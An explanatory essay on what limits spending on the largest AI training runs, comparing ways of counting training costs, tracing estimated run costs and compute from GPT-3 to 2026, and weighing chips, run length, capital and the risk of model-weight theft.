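# What limits spending on the largest AI training runs, and the part played by secrecy and theft risk

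## The question and how the cost of a training run is counted

A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model. For the most capable systems, it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars. Deciding how big to make it is partly a technical question and partly a business one, which depends on how many chips a company can get, how long it will wait, how much money it can raise, how much better a bigger model turns out to be, and what else the same chips could be doing. Another consideration is that a trained model is a computer file, which can be copied.

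In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance at the research group GovAI, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expected governments to try to steal from companies pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of work, and they thought a determined state would be extremely hard to keep out. The paper on GPT-3, a language model from the developer OpenAI, had 31 authors, and developers like these each had a laptop and some access to the models. The machines running the models also depended on very complex software (the Linux kernel alone is over 20 million lines of code). In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that when he and Heim wrote the essay, Anthropic's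 security team was only himself and one colleague, both part-time.

Ladish and Heim were worried about what a reckless group might do with a stolen model. A commenter under the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site, asked how the risk of theft affects a company's budget. If somebody is likely to steal the model, its competitive edge will wear away, so the company should be willing to pay less for it. The commenter asked whether this partly explained why there were no billion-dollar runs, and added that engineering-heavy research is naturally more spread out and harder to steal.

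Another commenter disagreed, arguing that film studios and software companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on single files that anyone can copy, and that fairly affordable insurance should cover the theft risk. This commenter thought that billion-dollar models probably weren't worth the risk yet, but that a $1 billion model almost certainly would be once a $100 million model reached human level. Someone replied that insurance might cover the company's own losses, but that nobody would sell a policy against human extinction. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter doubted that espionage mattered much, since very little of the research that advances AI spreads between researchers that way.

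The reply about risk and reward implies that theft does matter. If a model is "not yet worth the risk", its expected profit, after allowing for theft, is less than its cost, and a lower chance of theft would shrink the shortfall. The two commenters therefore mostly disagree about whether theft reduces the expected profit slightly or removes most of it.

In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan later reasoned that if several governments could steal an AGI as soon as a company built it, nobody should be putting serious money into building one. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, and he wrote that he was confused. He was puzzled that spending was so high, whereas the 2022 commenter had proposed theft to explain an apparent shortage of spending. Any account of the theft risk has to be consistent with both observations, and checking that requires a clear definition of "a billion-dollar run".

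### What a run produces

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to compute an output from an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

The weights start out random. In pre-training, the chips process a very large body of text. For each passage, they calculate the model's prediction of the next word, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Post-training adjusts the same weights further, using examples of good answers and rewards for solved tasks, until the model follows instructions and can work through problems. The two stages together are the final training run. Developers run experiments beforehand, many of them small runs that test a method or a mixture of data. Research compute is the computing used for both experiments and final runs. Inference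 means running a finished model to answer requests. It leaves the weights unchanged, and its cost rises with the number of users.

Developers also accumulate know-how, including methods, code, recipes for data and experience of what goes wrong. The commenter's suggestion depends on weights being a single file in one place, while know-how is spread across a whole staff. That is right about know-how as a whole but doubtful about individual pieces of it. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called algorithmic secrets much harder to protect, because a secret can be a couple of lines of code and still speed up a rival's research. If so, a company that moved its money from big runs into research to avoid theft might still be vulnerable to it.

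### Four ways to count the cost

Developers of the leading models rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University, is the most careful attempt. It covers 45 frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training computation when they were released, and counts their cost in several ways.

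The narrowest count is the amortised cost. The chips are still there when the run ends, so the run should only pay for the value they lost while it was using them, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which works out at about 28% a year, because newer chips keep offering more computation for the money. For the run itself they used a straight-line approximation:

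amortised hardware cost ≈ value at the start of the run × 0.32 per year × length of the run in years

(The 0.32 is the same rate of decline expressed as a continuous rate.) A three-month run on new chips is therefore charged about 8% of what they cost. If the chips are two years old when the run begins, they have lost roughly half their value, and the charge falls to about 4% of the original price. By this count, Google's Gemini Ultra cost less than OpenAI's GPT-4, $30 million against $40 million, even though it took more computation. This is partly because Google makes its own chips and partly because those chips had been around for two years.

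The cloud rental method is simpler. It multiplies the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by what a cloud provider charged per chip-hour at the time. That rate already includes energy, networking and the provider's profit. The totals are about twice as high as amortised cost on average. Cottier and colleagues think this overstates what frontier developers pay, since most of them own their hardware or have private deals.

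Another measure is the price of buying the whole cluster, which someone has to fund before the run can start. For GPT-4 this was an estimated $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost. Across all the models studied, it was between 10 and 100 times the amortised cost.

The widest count, full development cost, adds the experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and research staff pay, including company shares. The team estimated that all of this took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. This method needs a lot of information about each model, and the team applied it to only four.

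The table shows how the choice of measure changes the reported cost of one model. It also shows what a reported billion dollars on each measure implies for the amortised cost of the final run.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Amortised cost of the final run if this measure comes to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Cloud rental price | about $80 million | about $500 million |
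| Full development cost | about $140–190 million | about $210–290 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | about $50 million |

Two of the GPT-4 figures are calculated from the study's results. The rental figure is based on the average ratio of two to one. The development figure is the $90 million hardware cost that Cottier and colleagues estimated for all of GPT-4's development, divided by hardware's share of the total, which they put at 47–65% across the four models. The right-hand column is based on GPT-4's proportions, which won't hold exactly for other models. A longer run uses up more of the cluster's value, so the gap between purchase price and amortised cost narrows.

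So the same phrase can describe runs that differ twentyfold in cost. GPT-4, which OpenAI released within a year of the commenter's question, was very nearly a billion-dollar model if you count the cost of the cluster, but fell short by a factor of 25 if you count amortised cost. The estimates are also rough. The team says those for models trained on graphics chips (GPUs), like GPT-4, are accurate to within a factor of three or four, so the $40 million could be anything from about $10 million to $160 million.

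Theft of a model's weights endangers the return on the money spent producing them, which includes the use of the chips, the experiments that made the run work, and salaries. The purchase price of the chips is probably the wrong measure of what is at risk, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the chips where they are, and the company can train another model on them or rent them out. The purchase price does matter to whether a company can raise the capital at all.

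### From dollars to computation

Dollars are also a poor guide to how large a run is in the technical sense. For that, the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Getting from one to the other takes two steps. A chip has a peak speed in FLOP per second, but in a real run it achieves only a part of it, because it spends time waiting for data or for other chips. That part is its utilisation. Peak speed times utilisation times 3,600 seconds gives the work one chip does in an hour. Divide the size of the run by this and you have the chip-hours; multiply by the price and you have the cost:

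cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a billion dollars buys 500 million hours on the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. If the chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and runs at 35% utilisation, it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The price, peak speed and utilisation are round working assumptions, and none describes a particular developer's run.

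Neither the price nor the utilisation is known for most frontier runs, and the answer moves in direct proportion to both.

| Computation that $1 billion buys | $1 per chip-hour | $2 per chip-hour | $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% utilisation | 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 35% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% utilisation | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

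The largest entry in the table is eight times the smallest, though both assume the same chip and the same billion dollars. A run of 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore costs about $350 million at the table's lowest hourly price and highest efficiency, and $2.8 billion at its highest price and lowest efficiency. An outsider who knows precisely how much computation a run used can still be badly wrong about its cost. A faster chip at the same hourly price would raise every entry, so a billion dollars does not buy a fixed amount of training from one year to the next.

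The $2 case also shows how the measures differ for a longer run. Spread over 100,000 chips, 500 million chip-hours take 5,000 hours, or about seven months. If each chip, with its share of server and network, costs $40,000 to buy (another assumption), the cluster costs $4 billion. Under the amortisation rule, the run's share of that is about $740 million if the chips were new at the start, and electricity is extra. The purchase price is then only about five times the amortised cost, compared with twenty times for GPT-4.

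### Where the money went in the models of 2020 to 2023

The four models in the full count were GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Hardware accounted for 47–65% of the development cost, staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. In Epoch AI's online summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the top of the hardware range is 67%. If only salaries and benefits are counted, not equity, the staff share falls to between a fifth and a third.

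In these accounts, electricity costs very little compared with the chips, despite the attention it gets. Power can still hold a developer back, since a cluster can't run without a grid connection. Staff cost is surprisingly large. Its share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, because the number of credited contributors also rose, from 25 to 284.

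The staff figures are the least certain part of the study because Cottier and colleagues had lists of contributors but no timesheets. For most of the models, they guessed that a typical contributor gave about a fifth of a working year's effort, at a median compensation of $330,000. They warn against projecting the staff share of the cost onto later models. The study leaves out the cost of data-centre buildings and of acquiring data.

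Even so, the breakdown bears on the commenter's contrast between big runs and engineering-heavy research, because most of the money for GPT-4, a model remembered for its size, went to the engineering side. On the figures above, the final run accounted for between a fifth and a third of the model's development cost, and experiments and staff accounted for the rest.

It is hard to tell from outside whether that is still true, because the companies' accounts do not itemise runs. In the prospectus for its share offering, published in October 2026, Anthropic described its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it divides this between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The capacity cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33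 billion a year earlier, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) also reported. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. That is almost six times the cost of a billion-dollar final run, but the published figures do not show whether Anthropic carried one out.

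## What the largest runs have cost since 2020

When the commenter asked about billion-dollar runs in May 2022, GPT-3 was two years old, and a common estimate of its training cost was under $5 million. A billion dollars was about 200 times that. The largest runs have grown much larger since then, but the leading developers no longer disclose the size of their runs, so almost every later figure is an outsider's estimate.

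The table lists the runs with usable estimates. OpenAI's own paper gives the computation for GPT-3, and *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports the price, which the cloud provider Lambda suggested. The FLOP figures for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and GPT-4.5 come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 is a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The costs are not all measured the same way, so the table gives the measure beside each one.

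| Model | Released | Computation (FLOP) | Cost of the final run | Measure | Estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | over $4.6 million | cloud provider's estimate | Lambda |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | amortised hardware and energy | Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | amortised hardware and energy | Cottier and colleagues |
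| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from the list; about 2.3 × 10²⁶ from the hardware | about $390 million | cloud rental | calculated from inputs by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | amortised and rental (same result) | Epoch AI |

Training GPT-4.5 cost roughly five times as much as training GPT-4 on a like-for-like basis. The figures of $40 million for GPT-4 and $390 million for GPT-4.5 differ about tenfold, but the first is an amortised cost and the second is based on rental prices, which were about twice the amortised cost when GPT-4 was trained.

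Grok 4 is easier to compare with the others because Epoch AI estimated its cost both ways. Epoch AI started from what xAI had said about the resources behind its previous model, Grok 3, assumed how far xAI had scaled up from there, and arrived at 246 million hours on H100 chips. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, this comes to $490 million. The amortised cost, including 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, is also $490 million. Electricity accounts for only $25–62 million of that, at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed.

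Both methods start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that figure, and Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague. The chip-hours also don't quite match the FLOP figure. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of the peak speed assumed in the previous section, which is higher than the best case considered there. xAI may have used less precise, faster arithmetic for part of the run, or one of the two numbers may be inaccurate.

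Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the three low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ends gives $1.19 billion. Totals this extreme are much less likely than the percentiles suggest, because all three inputs would have to be low together or high together. The geometric midpoints of the ranges multiply to about $390 million, the figure in the table. If the inputs are independent and log-normally distributed, there is about a 3% chance that the run cost more than $1 billion.

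The same midpoints imply 185 million chip-hours for GPT-4.5. At 35% utilisation that is 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the figure in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the model's cluster and training time than about its FLOP, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.

### The trend, and what people forecast

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend through their 45 frontier models and found that the amortised cost of a final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), or doubled about every nine months. They got similar rates from rental prices (2.6) and from the purchase price of the clusters (2.5). Leaving out the models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is the hardest to estimate, raised the rate to 2.9. The most expensive run in their data for 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, at $600,000. If the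 trend continued, they wrote, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and possibly sooner.

I think this trend answers a good part of the 2022 question.

If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it will reach a billion dollars in about three years and eight months, in late 2026. The absence of a billion-dollar run in 2022 therefore needed no special explanation, because on that trend such a run was more than four years away. The risk of theft could still have kept spending from growing faster than 2.4-fold a year, but that effect would be much harder to detect than a missing run.

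Costs then rose a little faster than the trend. Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives about $310 million for July 2025, but Grok 4 cost $490 million. Computation grew about 24-fold between the two models while amortised cost grew twelvefold, so a dollar bought roughly twice as much computation. At 2.4-fold annual growth in cost from Grok 4, the first billion-dollar run would have appeared around May 2026.

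The published estimates include no billion-dollar run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date in 2023 dollars, and the latest observation, from July 2026, is still in the hundreds of millions. This is limited evidence that no run has cost more, because the database has costs for only some models. The line could be flat because the largest runs have stopped growing or because nobody has estimated the cost of newer ones.

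Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected training costs to rise sooner than they did. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that one might cost $10 billion by 2025, according to Meyer. In April 2024, as Cottier and colleagues paraphrase him, he thought developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. A few months later he said that current models cost about $100 million and that some in training were "more like a billion", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*.

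GPT-4.5 was probably in training at about that time, since Epoch AI thinks the run began in May 2024 and ended in September. At rental prices, it cost about five times as much as GPT-4. Amodei's remark seems to treat GPT-4 as a $100 million model, which would make GPT-4.5 roughly a $500 million one. His figure would then be off by a factor of about two, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and he did not say which costs he was including. He may also have meant another company's model, or one that was never released. Anthropic's own releases from this period were much cheaper. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", a remark that Epoch AI used for its list, and comments from Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, in the same range.

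The $10 billion forecast was much less accurate. Grok 4, the most expensive run of 2025 with a published estimate, cost a twentieth of that. OpenAI's accounts show that it almost certainly did not spend $10 billion on one run either. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, TechSpot reported. A $10 billion run would have used more than half of the research budget, which also had to cover staff and experiments.

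### How the figures disappeared

The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and its training computation, so anyone could work out a price. Three years later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the size, hardware and training computation, citing competition and safety. Meyer notes that press reports of GPT-4's size ranged from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would say only that training had cost "more than" $100 million. That is at least two and a half times the amortised estimate but would fit the full development cost, and Altman did not say which of the two he meant.

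Outsiders now have three ways to estimate the computation used to train a model, given here from most to least reliable. If the developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, they can calculate the computation almost directly. If not, they can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, as with GPT-4. When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to computation, using models whose computation it knows, and reads off the computation that matches the model's score. Its estimate is the median across all the tests.

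Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known training computation of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2. The method also depends on the new model having been trained about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If a developer has found a better way to train, its model scores higher for the same computation, and the method overstates the size of the run. The method fails altogether for reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, because a high score may come from that computation rather than from a bigger training run.

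The effect is plain in Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models. Those nine come from companies such as Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and xAI, and none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, only a judgement that they probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude Opus 4 was larger than Anthropic's Sonnet models and guessed that it took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that much compute would cost between $80 million and $320 million.

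Training costs are even harder to estimate for the models of 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was already out, so Epoch AI had either no estimate for it or a smaller one. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists no training estimate for either. xAI has announced a model with 10 trillion parameters, but the cost also depends on how much data xAI trains it on and how many of the parameters are active for each word, which in many recent models is a small fraction.

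Share offerings have revealed some of what AI developers spend on computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to find out what they spent on research compute, and hoped for more data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic went public. Anthropic's prospectus, published that October, showed that serving customers took less than a third of its computing bill for the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, but it did not itemise training runs. Outsiders can therefore no longer directly check the premise of the 2022 question, that nobody has carried out a billion-dollar run.

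### What the budgets imply

In early 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect much higher spending. Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in The Information's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that the company expected to spend $665 billion on running and training its models through 2030. *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, a Decoder article based on that report, gives training costs of $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. The forecast's separate figure of $25 billion for 2026 is cash burn, the amount by which the company's spending exceeds its income. The $32 billion for training is plausible, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing commitments for all purposes in 2026 at about $50 billion.

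Most of this money goes on experiments and other research. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Applying the lowest and highest of these shares to OpenAI's forecast gives:

$32 billion × 9.6% ≈ $3.1 billion

$32 billion × 22.6% ≈ $7.2 billion

By this estimate, OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would together cost between $3.1 billion and $7.2 billion. The lower end deserves more weight because it uses OpenAI's own share for final runs, while the upper end uses the share from MiniMax, which spent only $141 million on research compute in the year studied.

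The estimate depends on what OpenAI counts as training. In 2024 it reported $3 billion for training and a separate amount for research compute, and nobody outside the company knows how it separated the two. Final runs took about 16% of that $3 billion. If the $32 billion also excludes research compute, the same share puts final runs at about $5.1 billion, which is still within the range.

Estimating the cost of the largest run from the total requires an assumption about its share. In 2024 OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million, and GPT-4.5 accounted for four-fifths of that on the midpoint estimate. If the largest run took the same share in 2026, it would cost $2.5 billion or more. But 2024 may have been unusual, because GPT-4.5 was a deliberate attempt at a much bigger model. A developer can also spread its budget over several medium-sized runs, or train one base model and release many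 updated versions of it. Even so, to keep every final run below $1 billion, OpenAI would need at least four of them at the bottom of the range for the total and eight at the top.

The final-run share could also have fallen since 2024. For all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 to cost less than a billion dollars together, the share would have to drop to about 3%, a third of its earlier level. That could happen if experiments have grown much faster than final runs, but it would be a large change in two years. The $32 billion was also a forecast, and OpenAI may have spent less.

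The same calculation is less conclusive for Anthropic. Applying shares of 9.6% and 22.6% to Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026 gives $570 million and $1.3 billion for all final runs in those six months. Even these figures may be too high, because the estimate includes the computing that Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude. Spending has risen steeply since. Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, the year in which Amodei first predicted billion-dollar models. Anthropic could now afford a billion-dollar run several times over, but it is unclear whether it has chosen to carry one out. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns,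 according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

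## Limits of chips, time and capital

A training run's cost is the number of chip-hours it uses times the price per chip-hour, so spending on one run is limited by the size of the developer's largest cluster and how long the developer is willing to wait. In 2022 that limit was far below a billion dollars.

### A billion dollars in chips and days

Renting an A100, the Nvidia chip used for many of the largest training runs of 2022, cost about $1.50 an hour. A billion dollars would have paid for 667 million hours, or about 280,000 chips running for 100 days. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year using 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35% of the A100's peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that takes 53 million chip-hours, or about 22,000 chips running for 100 days. Renting them at $1.50 an hour would cost $80 million, which agrees with the rental cost given earlier.

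Buying 280,000 chips would have been very hard. If GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million, one of this size would have cost about $10 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales to all its customers were $10.6 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022, so a single developer would have had to buy nearly a year's worth.

By 2024 developers were building their largest clusters with H100s. At about $2 an hour each, a billion dollars pays for 100,000 H100s for about 200 days. xAI switched on a cluster of that size in the second half of 2024, and OpenAI's cluster for GPT-4.5 was probably no larger. So the hardware for a billion-dollar run existed, but the developer would have had to give one of the world's largest clusters to a single model for more than half a year.

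Two years later, the same run needs only a small share of a leading developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its total computing power. The estimate is based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed for 2025, about 1.9 gigawatts. A tenth of those chips could complete a billion-dollar run in four months. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic almost certainly had much less capacity than OpenAI.

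At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, one gigawatt supports about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The largest single data centres of 2026 draw roughly one gigawatt, and one of them could do a billion dollars' worth of training in 23 days.

### Why developers do not simply run for longer

OpenAI could have spent a billion dollars training a model on GPT-4's cluster by running it for almost three and a half years. A run started in May 2022 would have ended in October 2025 after about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would have used the training methods of 2022. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, which probably took nearly as much computation at about two-fifths of the cost, and xAI had released Grok 4, which took about twice as much computation.

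A short calculation gives the best length for a run. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date and has to decide when to start. A dollar buys more useful training every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. If the developer has to buy all its chips at the start, a growing budget is another reason to wait. Call the combined yearly rate of improvement g. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, with chips, methods and money that are behind those of the deadline by a factor of e^(gL). The useful training it completes is therefore proportional to

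L × e^(−gL)

Lengthening the run raises L, at a proportional rate of 1/L, and lowers the other factor at a proportional rate of g. The product is largest where these rates are equal:

L = 1/g

If the combined improvement is fourfold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. A three-month run that ends on the same date still achieves about two-thirds as much useful training as the 8.7-month run. The run of almost three and a half years would achieve about a ninth as much.

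In *The longest training run*, a 2022 report for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues derived this rule and worked out the best length for a training run under different assumptions about what improves while the developer waits.

| What improves | Combined rate g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
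| Chips, methods and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with new chips added during the run | no single rate | 10.2 months |

The last row, which Epoch AI added in May 2026, describes a developer that can pause a run, save it and continue on a larger cluster. It doesn't need to delay the start to benefit from a bigger budget, because it can spend new money as it arrives. It still has a reason to wait for better methods if it has to commit to its methods at the start.

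The weakest number in the original calculation was the rate at which methods improve, which came from research on image recognition. Epoch AI now estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or about fourfold combined. That gives a best length for a training run of 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for methods, from about 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. With the same rate for chips, these give best lengths of seven to nine months, so the result does not depend much on which estimate is right.

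A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* objected that developers routinely save their runs and can resume them with an improved learning method. That would make longer runs more attractive. Resuming works for some improvements, such as better data, but a new model design may make the old weights unusable.

Developers don't seem to plan their runs by this rule. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested it on 95 runs. The longest had taken six months, which exceeded only the tightest of the proposed limits. But longer runs didn't use worse chips, as would be expected if developers were trading time against better chips. The average run used a chip that had been on the market for two and a half years and delivered about half as much computation per dollar as the best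 available. New chips also come out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and methods were too hard to predict for this kind of planning.

In a comment on the test, one of Epoch AI's researchers defended the limit of about a year but conceded that developers mostly decide how long to train by weighing the improvement they can see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. That loss doesn't depend on the age of the chips, so it is another reason to keep runs short.

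The biggest training runs have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's data on 38 large language models. At that rate, they would reach the best length around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in computation.

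The best length for a training run also roughly limits what a developer can sensibly spend with a given cluster. The table uses 8.7 months as the limit for every year, although the actual limit will have changed with the rate of progress.

| Year | Large cluster of the time | Time to spend $1 billion | Cost of an 8.7-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22,000 A100s at $1.50 an hour | 3.4 years | $210 million |
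| 2024 | 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour | 7 months | $1.3 billion |
| 2026 | 900,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour | 23 days | $11 billion |

### Spreading one run over more chips

A developer short of time can train on more chips for a shorter period, but the way training works limits how far this can go. Without that limit, a developer could use ten times as many chips for a tenth as long. As Sevilla and colleagues point out, the best plan for a developer that rents would then seem to be to wait until just before the deadline and rent a huge number of the newest chips.

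In a typical large run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and calculate corrections to its weights from their own batch of text. The groups then average their corrections and update their copies before starting the next step. Adding groups lets the model learn from more text in each step, but past a certain point the extra text hardly improves the averaged correction, and the run needs almost as many steps as before. The developer can instead divide the same amount of text among more groups, but each group then has less to calculate per step and spends more of its time exchanging corrections. This lowers the chips' utilisation and raises the cost of the same training.

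More chips also mean more breakdowns. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its engineers noted in their logbook that they couldn't keep a cluster of 128 eight-chip machines (about a thousand chips) training for more than one or two days at a time, because so many failures needed repair by hand. With the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 280,000 would have stopped every five to ten minutes. Developers have since automated much of the repair work, and runs on tens of thousands of chips are now routine, but a developer with $10 billion to spend on chips in 2022 would have had to solve this problem too.

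Few places can supply a gigawatt of electricity, which is a reason to divide a run between sites. The sites can be in different cities if the connection between them is fast enough. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds to send it, leaving the chips idle for much of the run, while a link of 10 terabits a second would take 1.6 seconds. Distance matters much less, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five milliseconds. The developer mainly needs a lot of fibre, which is a small expense beside a cluster that costs tens of billions of dollars.

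Google has already trained a model, Gemini Ultra, on chips in several data centres, and found its own network fast enough to keep them synchronised. At 35% utilisation over 100 days, the training would have needed about 60,000 of Google's chips, whose peak speed is slightly lower than an A100's. So even by combining sites in 2023, Google probably used less than a quarter of the chips that a billion-dollar run would have needed in 2022.

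A billion-dollar training run would fit on one of the sites now planned for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five sites with a combined computing load of 1.43 gigawatts, including 430 megawatts at the largest. At 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the largest site could complete the run in under two months. A $10 billion run would take about 18 months there, twice the best length for a run, but a little over five months on all five sites together. Training across sites is therefore more important for a $10 billion run than for a $1 billion run.

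### What developers could raise

In 2022, independent developers found money as hard to get as chips. Anthropic's founders raised "hundreds of millions" of dollars after leaving OpenAI in 2021, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI had received $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and a $1 billion training run would have used all of it. Neither sum would have covered a $10 billion cluster. The companies could have rented one instead, but only if a cloud provider had bought the chips.

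By contrast, Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $76 billion in 2021 and could have bought such a cluster outright. A lack of capital explains why a start-up didn't carry out a billion-dollar run, but Google must have had other reasons, such as the difficulty of getting the chips or doubts about what a bigger model would earn.

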